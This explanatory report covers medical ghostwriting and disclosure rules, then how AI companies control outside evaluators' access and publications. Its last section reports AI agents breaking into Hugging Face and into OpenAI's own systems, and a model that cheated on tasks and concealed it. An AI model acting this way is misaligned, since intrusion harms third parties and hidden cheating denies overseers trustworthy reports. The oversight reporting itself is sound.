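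In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancer won the release of Monsanto's internal emails. In one from 2015, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. TerraDaily reported that in another email, a scientist asked whether the team behind that review and another study could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

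New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the matter in 2017 and said it found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. The journal did nothing, and the review stayed in use.

Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes measured how widely the ghostwritten glyphosate review was cited and described their results in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of the papers that cited it did not mention its origins. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited it without any warning even after 2017. Health New Zealand did so in its 2024 guidelines for public health officers.

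Citations show that people used the review, but not whether it changed their decisions. In *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Melanie Kah, who studies pesticides at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that regulators do their own very detailed work and that the review probably matters little to current decisions, though she was glad to see it retracted. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, thought the review had influenced a 2016 report that cited it, written for New Zealand's environmental regulator.

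Leaving the review in print also gave people a reason to trust it. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper, reports that when Wikipedia editors tried to note the review's origins, others replied that a peer-reviewed journal had published and never retracted it.

### Why the journal retracted it

On 25 July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper. The co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said this was the first complaint he had received. The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared in late November. Van den Berg acknowledged to Retraction Watch that the journal could have acted in 2017, calling it a case of "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier" (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025).

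Most of his reasons concerned authorship. Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without being named as authors, so he could not tell how far the conclusions were the authors' own. According to Nestle (2026), he added that Monsanto might have paid the authors without their disclosing it. He also objected that the review relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed. He took no position on whether it does. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to his questions.

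Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's part.

### The case for reversing the retraction

Sixty-six researchers published an editorial in July 2026 asking the journal to reinstate the review. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no error or fraud and that a journal should answer a disputed paper with a scientific rebuttal. They say the studies he faulted the review for omitting belonged to other companies, so Monsanto could not have shared them. Later reviewers and regulators who did see those studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have affected its assessment and that its staff had understood Monsanto's connection to the review.

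The organiser, Christopher Borgert, is a consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. He told Undark, in *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), that Monsanto had no part in the editorial. He had paid more than $6,400 to make it free to read in an earlier journal, from which he later withdrew it, and he said he hoped Bayer or someone else would cover the fee. Ten of the 66 signatories declared recent jobs, consulting, or legal or regulatory work connected with glyphosate, and the other 56 declared nothing. The group also disclosed that it had used AI to assemble the authors' summaries into a rough first draft. Readers of the 2000 review were not given comparable information about its first draft.

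Kaurov and Oreskes also have interests. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for their research, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry.

Borgert and colleagues are persuasive about the missing studies, because authors can't review data they have no right to see. They are also right that most regulators still consider glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic".

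Some of their other support is weaker. They rely on a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. A Monsanto employee was openly a co-author of that review, and its publisher, Taylor & Francis, is now investigating it. They also cite a 2016 review by "four independent expert panels". Williams was its lead author, and the journal corrected it in 2018. That year, three of his glyphosate papers were corrected because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's involvement.

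In the Undark interview, Borgert said he would expect Monsanto staff to have given the authors written summaries of the studies. If the authors really had only edited and signed the review, he conceded, the Monsanto scientists "probably should have been authors". But he would not call that ghostwriting, because the review had thanked the scientists by name.

Taylor & Francis is also investigating a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Heydens had listed Greim, Kier and Kirkland as names Monsanto might add to its new paper. That doesn't show who wrote their earlier papers, and Kirkland says he and Kier wrote the 2013 one alone. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd".

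### Why correction takes so long

Secrecy explains part of the delay. Critics could see from the Study 329 article that the drug had missed its main targets, but they could not see the 1998 memo until an FDA hearing in February 2004. Even then, confidentiality orders barred the release of other Paxil documents, according to Healthy Skepticism, a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion. But the Monsanto emails were public for eight years before the journal acted. No one who had read the court files filed a complaint, and the people responsible for correcting the literature do not seem to have been reading them.

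Journals also have little to gain from a retraction. Here the motive for not retracting is more likely embarrassment than money, since a retraction would mean admitting that the journal had published the article over its own referees' objections. Murgatroyd alleges that the psychiatry academy gets up to 30% of its income from reprints and article downloads, but sales of one old article can't add much to that total.

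Retracting Study 329 would also mean overruling eminent colleagues. The nine authors who defended it wrote that its authors included virtually every academic in North America then studying the treatment of childhood depression. A professional society for child psychiatrists would have struggled to find specialists without a connection to them. Van den Berg had an easier task, because he had not been the editor in 2000 and none of the review's authors was contesting the charge. Elsevier publishes both journals, so the publisher's policy is unlikely to explain why only one of them retracted.

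Editors are probably cautious because authors can sue over a retraction that damages their reputation. Martin consulted so many lawyers, which suggests that he took the danger seriously. Joanna Le Noury, who worked on the reanalysis of Study 329, said such work would be easier if journals were "less nervous". Yet the expression of concern followed a lawsuit that demanded a retraction, so legal pressure can also push a journal to act.

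False authorship and false findings call for different remedies. Other researchers can check a trial's findings against its data, whoever wrote the report. If the findings hold up, correcting the list of authors may be enough. Study 329's findings did not hold up, so the case for retracting it is stronger than the case for retracting the glyphosate review.

Readers value a review for its authors' judgement, so checking the findings isn't enough. The scientific rebuttal that Borgert and colleagues wanted would not have told readers whose judgement they were getting. A correction naming the Monsanto writers could have told them, but someone would first have had to establish who wrote which parts. Borgert and colleagues reasonably complain that van den Berg apparently never asked the Monsanto scientists thanked in the review.

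## Have disclosure and authorship rules ended the practice?

Disclosure and authorship rules have not ended the practice but have changed it, and drug companies now often acknowledge the kind of writer they used to hide. In *Frequency and Characteristics of Trials Using Medical Writer Support*, Buck, Haslam and colleagues (2023) found that 141 of 270 cancer trial papers (52%) published in six leading journals between May 2021 and May 2022 acknowledged help from a medical writer. Among the 201 papers with industry funding, the share was 65%.

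Most journals don't define a paper as ghostwritten if it acknowledges its writer. Readers of those 141 papers could learn that a writer had helped, but usually not how much of the text the writer had produced or who had decided on the content.

### Thanking the writer

Many journals ask for a contribution statement listing who did what, and a note acknowledging anyone who helped with the writing. Editors once disagreed about whether to allow such help. Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, quotes a 1995 exchange in *JAMA*. DeBakey and DeBakey argued that writing up a study is part of thinking about it, because the writer may discover a flaw in the experiment or the analysis. They wanted to drive ghostwriters out of medicine, not acknowledge them. The *JAMA* editors Annette Flanagin and Drummond Rennie replied that many scientists need help with writing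 and that journals should disclose it rather than ban it.

The editors' view prevailed, and the share of industry-sponsored studies that acknowledged a professional writer doubled to nearly 35% between 2001–2002 and 2009–2010, according to *Professional medical writing support and the reporting quality*. Companies may have hired more writers or disclosed more of the ones they hired.

Contribution statements have gaps. When Matheson reviewed the ICMJE's rules in 2016, they encouraged these statements but did not require them. A proposed standard list of 14 kinds of contribution had no entry for initiating the study, owning the data or marketing the drug. Only authors had to declare their financial interests, so a writer who was not listed as an author did not have to name any clients.

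### Does professional help improve a paper?

Medical writers argue that their help makes trial reports more complete. *Professional medical writing support and the quality, ethics and timeliness* (Evuarherhe, Gattrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eight studies that compared 849 articles acknowledging a professional writer with 2,073 that did not.

Three of the studies measured how closely articles followed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. In all three, articles with a writer followed it more closely. In one, 39% of articles with a writer fully reported at least half of the items checked, compared with 21% of the others. Articles with a writer also reported fewer outcomes that the researchers had not planned in advance. In a study of trials behind newly approved drugs, papers with a writer appeared about 19 months after the last patient's visit, and the others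 after about 31 months. Abstracts were no more complete with a writer than without one.

The evidence is weaker than it appears. Five of the eight studies were conference presentations. The reviewers worked for a medical communications company or a drug company, and one of them was the lead author of three of the studies. All eight studies were observational, so the trials that used writers may have differed in other ways, such as larger budgets.

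In a newer study, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026) checked 71 trials in the blood cancer myeloma for "spin", wording that could mislead readers by playing up benefits or playing down bad results. They found it in 23% of the trials that acknowledged a writer and 47% of those that didn't. But spin appeared mostly in trials that had missed their main target, and 81% of the trials funded only by industry had met theirs, compared with 42% of those with only nonprofit funding. Writers may have had less bad news to disguise, and Singstock and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for this.

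Buck and colleagues' results point the other way. In the cancer trials they studied, 80% of papers with a writer reached a favourable conclusion, against 69% of the rest. They reported no association after adjusting for funding and other features of the trials, but the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 1.8 times as high with a writer both before and after the adjustment. The adjustment only widened the margin of error, so the study neither establishes an effect nor rules one out.

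Writers probably do make trial reports more complete, and a report that omits the main outcome or side effects is of little use. But these studies examined only trial reports, and companies had the most freedom in reviews and commentaries. Even a complete report can describe a trial that the company designed to make its drug look good.

### How a company can follow every rule

In the invented migraine example, the company could keep its plan, its agency and its message, and ask more of Professor Adams. Adams joins a call about the outline, sends back a page of serious comments, approves the final text and agrees to take responsibility for it. A note at the end thanks Brown for "medical writing support, funded by the manufacturer". Adams now has a fair claim to authorship and Brown is no longer a ghostwriter, but the company still chose Adams, the subject and the message.

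In *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* (2011), Alastair Matheson, who drew on 15 years as a medical writer, describes how a company can use the authorship criteria to keep its own people off the list of authors. The company can do most of the design, data collection and analysis, and all of the writing, but if it leaves final approval to the academic, the criteria disqualify its people and require the academic's name. It can also divide the work among so many employees that none does enough to count as an author. Matheson therefore calls the criteria a tool for the industry rather than an obstacle.

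Matheson accepts that many such academics do real work, but he objects that the company could replace them. If one professor declined, another would sign a paper with much the same content and the same commercial purpose.

Sismondo objects to ghost management on similar grounds. A company that credits the writer still controls which trials take place, how it analyses them, and which results appear and when. Sismondo and the philosopher Mathieu Doucet argued in 2010 that journals should stop publishing commercially sponsored research. That would be drastic, since industry helped pay for about two-thirds of the most cited recent trials.

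Matheson would rather label these papers. Among other proposals, Matheson wants journals to:

- name writers and companies as authors when they have done an author's share of the work;
- put a company among the first three authors if it controls the trial's data;
- print the name of the drug that the paper supports just below the authors' names;
- make a company lawyer sign a statement of who planned, wrote and paid for the paper.

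With labelling, useful trials would stay in print and readers would see immediately whose project each one was. But labelling would depend on companies' honesty, and the lawyer's signature is meant to make lying riskier. The ICMJE has since tightened its criteria, partly in response to such criticism, but it still treats authors as individuals and leaves hired writers in the acknowledgements.

### The industry's own guidelines

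Publication planners have their own code, Good Publication Practice. The current version, *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines for Company-Sponsored Biomedical Research* (2022), covers articles, conference posters, talks and plain-language summaries, and advises on planning, authorship and disclosure. Earlier versions condemned ghostwriting and paying people to lend their names to work they did not write.

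The code allows companies to pay authors. DeTora, DiBiasi and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped to write it, explain that a company may pay for an author's time at a fair market rate if it discloses the payment. One of them works for Excerpta Medica, the publisher Wyeth hired in the 1990s for its articles on obesity. Their position is more sensible than it may look, because an honest payment for real work would at least leave a record, whereas the people who signed Wyeth's hormone therapy articles apparently did so unpaid.

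The code is voluntary, though many companies base their internal rules on it. Earlier versions advised companies to write formal publication plans and set up steering committees to guide them, according to DIA Global Forum. The code is thus meant to make publication planning orderly and open, while Sismondo objects to companies planning the literature at all.

### Reporting what the funder did

Under the latest version of CONSORT, trial reports should state who funded the trial and what part the funder played in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says authors should also report whether the funder had the final decision on any of these. Free medical writing counts as support.

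The funder's role in a trial matters more than funding alone. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review in which industry-funded trials exaggerated a treatment's effect by an average of 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trials at high risk of influence from an industry funder exaggerated the effect by 12%, with a plausible range of 3% to 19%.

Authors have often ignored this requirement. Trial reports were already supposed to state the role of funders under the 2010 version of CONSORT, but half of a sample of 200 trials published in 2015 did not. Researchers found undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation in 26 of the 54 trials that declared only non-profit funding.

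Even perfect compliance with CONSORT would leave the company in charge. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce, as an example of good reporting, a statement from a trial funded by Merck, which "had a role in the study design, data collection, data analysis, data interpretation" and writing. The statement discloses Merck's role clearly, but readers still can't check the analysis. CONSORT also has no item on authorship and does not apply to reviews.

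### *JAMA*'s independent statisticians

*JAMA* once required more than disclosure. From 2005, if only the sponsor's employees had analysed a company-funded trial, the journal also required an analysis by a statistician at an academic institution. The rule addressed the kind of undisclosed company analysis that Gøtzsche and colleagues documented in Danish trials in 2007.

Companies could avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Elizabeth Wager, who helped write the first three versions of Good Publication Practice, and her colleagues reported in 2010 that *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials after the rule came in, with no such fall at the *Lancet* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Companies may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, or just the cost and delay of a second analysis.

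*JAMA* dropped its requirement for an independent analysis in 2013. The ICMJE never adopted the requirement, and its rules still did not require such an analysis in 2016, according to Matheson. A rule shared by all the leading journals would have been much harder to avoid.

### Open Payments

A 2010 US law requires drug and device companies to report what they pay to doctors and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, which now also covers some other health workers, such as nurse practitioners. CMS's *Data Overview* puts the total for 2025 at $14.67 billion, almost two-thirds of it for research. The 2024 figures in the table are as CMS (2025) first published them.

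| Type of payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $8.52 billion | $9.50 billion |
| General, including consulting and speaking fees and meals | $3.33 billion | $3.92 billion |
| Ownership and investment interests | $1.34 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Total | $13.19 billion | $14.67 billion |

General payments are the most relevant to opinion leaders, and they grew by about 18% in a year. Publicity has evidently not stopped companies from paying doctors. The American Medical Association points out that a payment doesn't necessarily mean undue influence (Healthcare Brew, *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*, 2026). Most doctors receive little. The median for general payments in 2024 was $172 per physician, according to CMS.

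The database has been useful to researchers such as Agha and Zeltzer, who needed such records to estimate how a fee to one doctor affected that doctor's colleagues. But companies can ask CMS to delay publishing some research payments for up to four years, by which time a new drug may be well established. The database also doesn't track authorship, so it wouldn't show that a professor had signed an agency's article without a fee.

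### Settlements and university rules

Some companies accepted limits on their publications to settle legal cases. In May 2008 Merck agreed to pay $58 million to 29 states over its promotion of Vioxx, according to the Federalist Society. Merck admitted no wrongdoing, but the settlement also prohibited it from ghostwriting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck settles states’ claims on Vioxx ads*.

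The federal government uses corporate integrity agreements, in which a company accused of misconduct promises to follow detailed rules, usually for five years. DeTora and colleagues count eight between 2009 and 2012 that dealt with publications. Babcock (2013) reports that the four from 2012 required strict authorship criteria, written agreements with authors and disclosure of funding. GlaxoSmithKline signed one of these four as part of the case that included Study 329.

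DeTora and colleagues credit these agreements with persuading drug companies to stop paying authors for their time, and some companies that had not signed one adopted similar rules voluntarily. It is less clear whether ghostwriting fell as a result. *PLoS Medicine*'s editors wrote in *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) that there was no evidence it had abated. Flanagin's and Wislar's surveys suggest a fall between 1996 and 2008, but that was before the eight agreements.

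Several US medical schools, including Stanford's, have barred their staff from company speaker bureaus. In 2010 the news organisation ProPublica checked company payment records and found that more than a dozen Stanford doctors had apparently broken the ban. The ban was therefore hard to enforce until outsiders could see the payments, which is an argument for disclosure.

University bans don't cover doctors in private practice, so companies can hire them for local talks. Professors under these bans can still advise companies or put their names on papers, unless other rules prevent it.

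In 2013, GlaxoSmithKline announced that it would voluntarily stop paying doctors to speak about its drugs. A company that does this alone gives its competitors an advantage in reaching other doctors, and GlaxoSmithKline partly reversed the policy in 2018.

### Does disclosure make advice better?

Most of these remedies assume that people will discount advice once they know about the adviser's interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. In one version, the volunteers learned that their adviser gained from a high estimate.

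Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers discounted the suggestions more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase, so their estimates ended up further from the truth. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the volunteers to discount the advice. They may also have felt that misleading the volunteers was acceptable once they had been warned.

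In later experiments, reported in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A doctor reading a journal alone would therefore face less of this pressure than one at a small dinner with the speaker.

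Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts of interest. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A professor who expects Open Payments to list a speaking fee might turn the fee down for the same reason, though the rising totals suggest that many don't.

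Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of disclosure on doctors by giving 269 US physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had paid for the trial than when the government had. Industry funding reduced their willingness about as much for good trials as for bad ones, so disclosure made them more suspicious without helping them tell which trials deserved suspicion.

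Disclosing conflicts of interest may not affect how peer reviewers rate a manuscript. In a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed authors' conflict-of-interest statements to only some reviewers and detected no difference in their ratings.

Disclosure seems to help most when readers can act on it, for example by checking the data or consulting a source without the same interest. Doctors can rarely do either for a new drug when its maker holds the data and has paid for most of the trials.

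### Suing the guest author

Universities, journals and licensing bodies have rarely punished guest authors, so some lawyers have proposed suing or prosecuting the guests. Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, argue that guest authorship is fraud. Many journals make authors sign a form saying that they meet the authorship criteria. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement, and the journal relies on that statement when it publishes the article. The guest gains a credential, while subscribers pay for an article that doesn't meet the journal's own standards.

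Stern and Lemmens suggest that readers sue together under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a US law against organised crime that also covers repeated fraud. Two guest-authored articles about the same drug within ten years could be enough for a claim. If a subscription costs $100 a year and the journal prints 100 articles in that time, each subscriber loses $1 on a fraudulent article. RICO triples damages, so 10,000 subscribers could claim $30,000 in total.

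Because of sums like that, Xavier Bosch and colleagues doubt, in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, that any law firm would take such a case. They propose claims with more money at stake. A patient harmed by a drug could sue the guest author of a misleading article if the patient's doctor had relied on it, even indirectly. The author could not escape liability by saying that the company had supplied only summaries of the data. One of Bosch's co-authors worked for a firm that represents injured patients, so he had both experience of this approach and an interest in it.

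They also point to the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cause the government to pay false bills. If a ghostwritten article led Medicare to pay for unapproved uses of a drug, its guest author might count as a conspirator. The Act lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and a medical writer would be well placed to do so. In the gabapentin case, which included allegations of ghostwriting, the whistleblower received $24.6 million of a $430 million settlement.

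All these proposals work best against the crudest guest authorship. In the revised migraine example, Adams can truthfully sign the journal's form, so Stern and Lemmens's theory wouldn't apply. An injured patient might still have a claim, but would have to prove that the article was misleading and that it affected the treatment.

### An article about glass

The US Supreme Court once punished a company for using a ghostwritten article. In 1926 Hartford-Empire was trying to patent a way of moulding glass, and the Patent Office was sceptical. Hartford's employees wrote an article praising the method and got William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it. Hartford obtained the patent, sued a competitor called Hazel-Atlas for infringing it, and won on appeal with the help of the article. Hazel-Atlas had suspected that Clarke hadn't written the article, but he wouldn't admit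 it.

Hartford's files came out years later in another case. In 1944 the Supreme Court overturned the judgment because Hartford had obtained it by fraud on the court. Hartford protested that the article was accurate, but the court replied that "truth needs no disguise". Stern and Lemmens argue that a drug company that cites its own ghostwritten articles in court should face similar penalties. Such penalties would make the articles less useful in lawsuits, though a company could still use them to influence doctors.

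### Free speech and the courts

Guest authors and companies might reply that the First Amendment protects them. Americans have a long-established right to publish anonymously, and a professor may sincerely agree with words someone else wrote. Bosch and colleagues answer that speech promoting a product gets less protection than political speech and that the Supreme Court has refused to protect fraud.

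That answer is sound for a false signature or invented data, but weaker for an accurate article. In *United States v. Caronia*, later in 2012, a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses, because the government had prosecuted him for his speech alone. In *ONY v. Cornerstone*, in 2013, the same court considered a drug maker's lawsuit over a journal article that compared its product with a competitor's. The defendants were the competitor, the article's authors and the journal's publisher. The court ruled that conclusions on a disputed scientific question were not false advertising if the authors had described genuine data accurately. Neither case was about who had written an article.

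Courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. In *Strom v. Scios* (2009), a federal judge allowed a False Claims Act case over a heart drug to proceed, partly on allegations that the company had sponsored ghostwritten articles. In 2010, a Boston jury found that Pfizer had violated RICO by marketing gabapentin for unapproved uses. Damages were tripled to $142 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2013. RICO can therefore work against misleading drug marketing, but the plaintiff in this case was a large health insurer that had lost millions of dollars, rather than a subscriber with a very small loss.

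As of January 2012, Bosch and colleagues knew of no case that named a guest author as a defendant, and no court appears to have ordered one to pay damages for signing a ghostwritten article since then. Murgatroyd's unsuccessful lawsuit over Study 329 was fairly close to the kind Stern and Lemmens had in mind, because he had paid to download the article. But he sued the journal's owner and publisher under a local consumer law, not the authors under RICO.

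## How do AI companies choose which outside researchers get early access or co-authorship?

AI companies choose most of their outside testers themselves, using broad criteria such as technical skill, and often keep some control over what the testers publish. In November 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released parts of its testing contracts. One excerpt required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. In 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to some arrangements that gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, more freedom to publish.

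Anyone can study a released model by paying to use it. Before the release, a researcher needs the company's permission, just as Sidney Gilman needed Elan's to see the bapineuzumab results early. After the release, researchers still need permission to study versions the company keeps private, including ones without the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

### Who gets to test an unreleased model

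OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some organisations run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Others review OpenAI's methods when its experiments would be too expensive to repeat. Individual experts try the model on problems from their own fields. For GPT-5, a panel worked through biological scenarios with a version that answers any request, then rated how useful the model's guidance was.

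OpenAI wants testers with specialist expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods, but it didn't explain how it chooses among organisations that fit this description. It has sometimes taken applications, as in December 2024, when its announcement *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models.

Anthropic has been more specific about independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in testing advanced models and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

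Companies also give early access for reasons other than testing. In June 2026 Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, to organisations in the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic had picked partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Even an eminent safety researcher wouldn't have met that criterion without such software to defend.

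METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and companies took part in 12. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR also occasionally tests other companies' models after release without the companies' help. An evaluator that fell out with OpenAI could still test its released models this way, but would lose access to unreleased versions and internal records.

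Outsiders cannot easily find out who has early access at any given time. METR (2026) treats the name of the developer it is working with as among its most restricted information. Only the researchers directly involved know the name, and they use codenames.

### Advice on how to test

OpenAI also advises its testers on methods. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators measuring a model's abilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and argues that a simpler setup can make a model look weaker than it is. In one British government test of hacking ability, for example, giving the model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59%.

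This is good advice, and it doesn't obviously favor OpenAI. A stronger setup may help sell the model by making it look more capable, but it also makes the model look more dangerous. OpenAI also asks evaluators to explain how they checked for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Testers can still use their own methods, and METR used its own setup and tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

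### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and refuses any made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It does accept a lot of free model use, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering.

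Free credits can be worth a great deal. METR used about $400,000 of them on one investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Most of that was a cost of the investigation itself, since METR's staff needed AI models to read more than a thousand very long records. Free use for METR's other research is closer to a subsidy, and an evaluator that no company had invited would have to raise the money elsewhere.

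### What testers may publish

OpenAI's published contract excerpts let testers use their findings in research papers only if the use is non-commercial, the paper discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and everything an unreleased model produces.

Waiting for the launch solves only part of this problem. Once OpenAI releases a model, its outputs no longer count as outputs of a non-public model. But the definition applies to each version separately, so results from a version without safeguards could stay confidential after the ordinary version comes out. Nobody else can check those results by repeating the test.

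Another, looser excerpt lets researchers publish results from generally available versions without written approval. Most of its secrecy obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets. The two excerpts use different names for the tester, so OpenAI may have offered different terms to different people.

OpenAI says it reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites reports that testers published after such reviews, including METR's report on GPT-5 and one on o1, an earlier model, by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

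METR has described these limits in unusual detail. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that in its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should regard those tests as audits. By November 2025 METR was publishing full reports, but it stated at the top of the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve it.

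The same condition applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the report as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

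OpenAI did let METR publish some unflattering findings. On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, and METR noted that it also concealed misbehaviour. When cheating counted as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human about 11 hours. When cheating counted as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours.

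The redactions that METR has described sound minor. After a reader asked, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

This is reassuring about the reports that came out, but it doesn't show how often a company has stopped a report or how often a tester has left something out because they expected an objection.

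### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited three people from AI safety organisations, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, to investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

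OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let METR quote only 30 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained over 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest.

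OpenAI also commented on the draft, and this time METR did change the draft's tone, structure and emphasis. METR's staff knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

On the other hand, OpenAI gave the investigators more than the two days on site it had first offered. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a fuller set of records. METR could also publish the terms of the engagement, which is why readers know about the restrictions.

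### Reports that companies can't veto

METR had already tried a freer arrangement in February and March 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response to their comments.

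METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses other ways the companies could influence it. A company could redact information about itself. It could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. METR avoided conspicuous comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

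METR said it dropped the claim partly because it needs good relations with the companies. A careful evaluator might have dropped such a weak claim anyway, but readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own employees. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started, and six METR employees now have company equipment and desks. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal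 AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says it keeps some information secret because it could help people with malicious intentions, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as how the company trains its models and how much computing power it has. Commercially sensitive information could include facts that matter for safety.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the report |
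|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four companies, February–March | Their best internal models, and private information on how they used and monitored AI | Redact its own information or withdraw unnoticed, but not veto the report |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's reasoning | Block conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Over 1,000 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Set the dates covered and redact non-public information |
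| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, much as employees can | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings |

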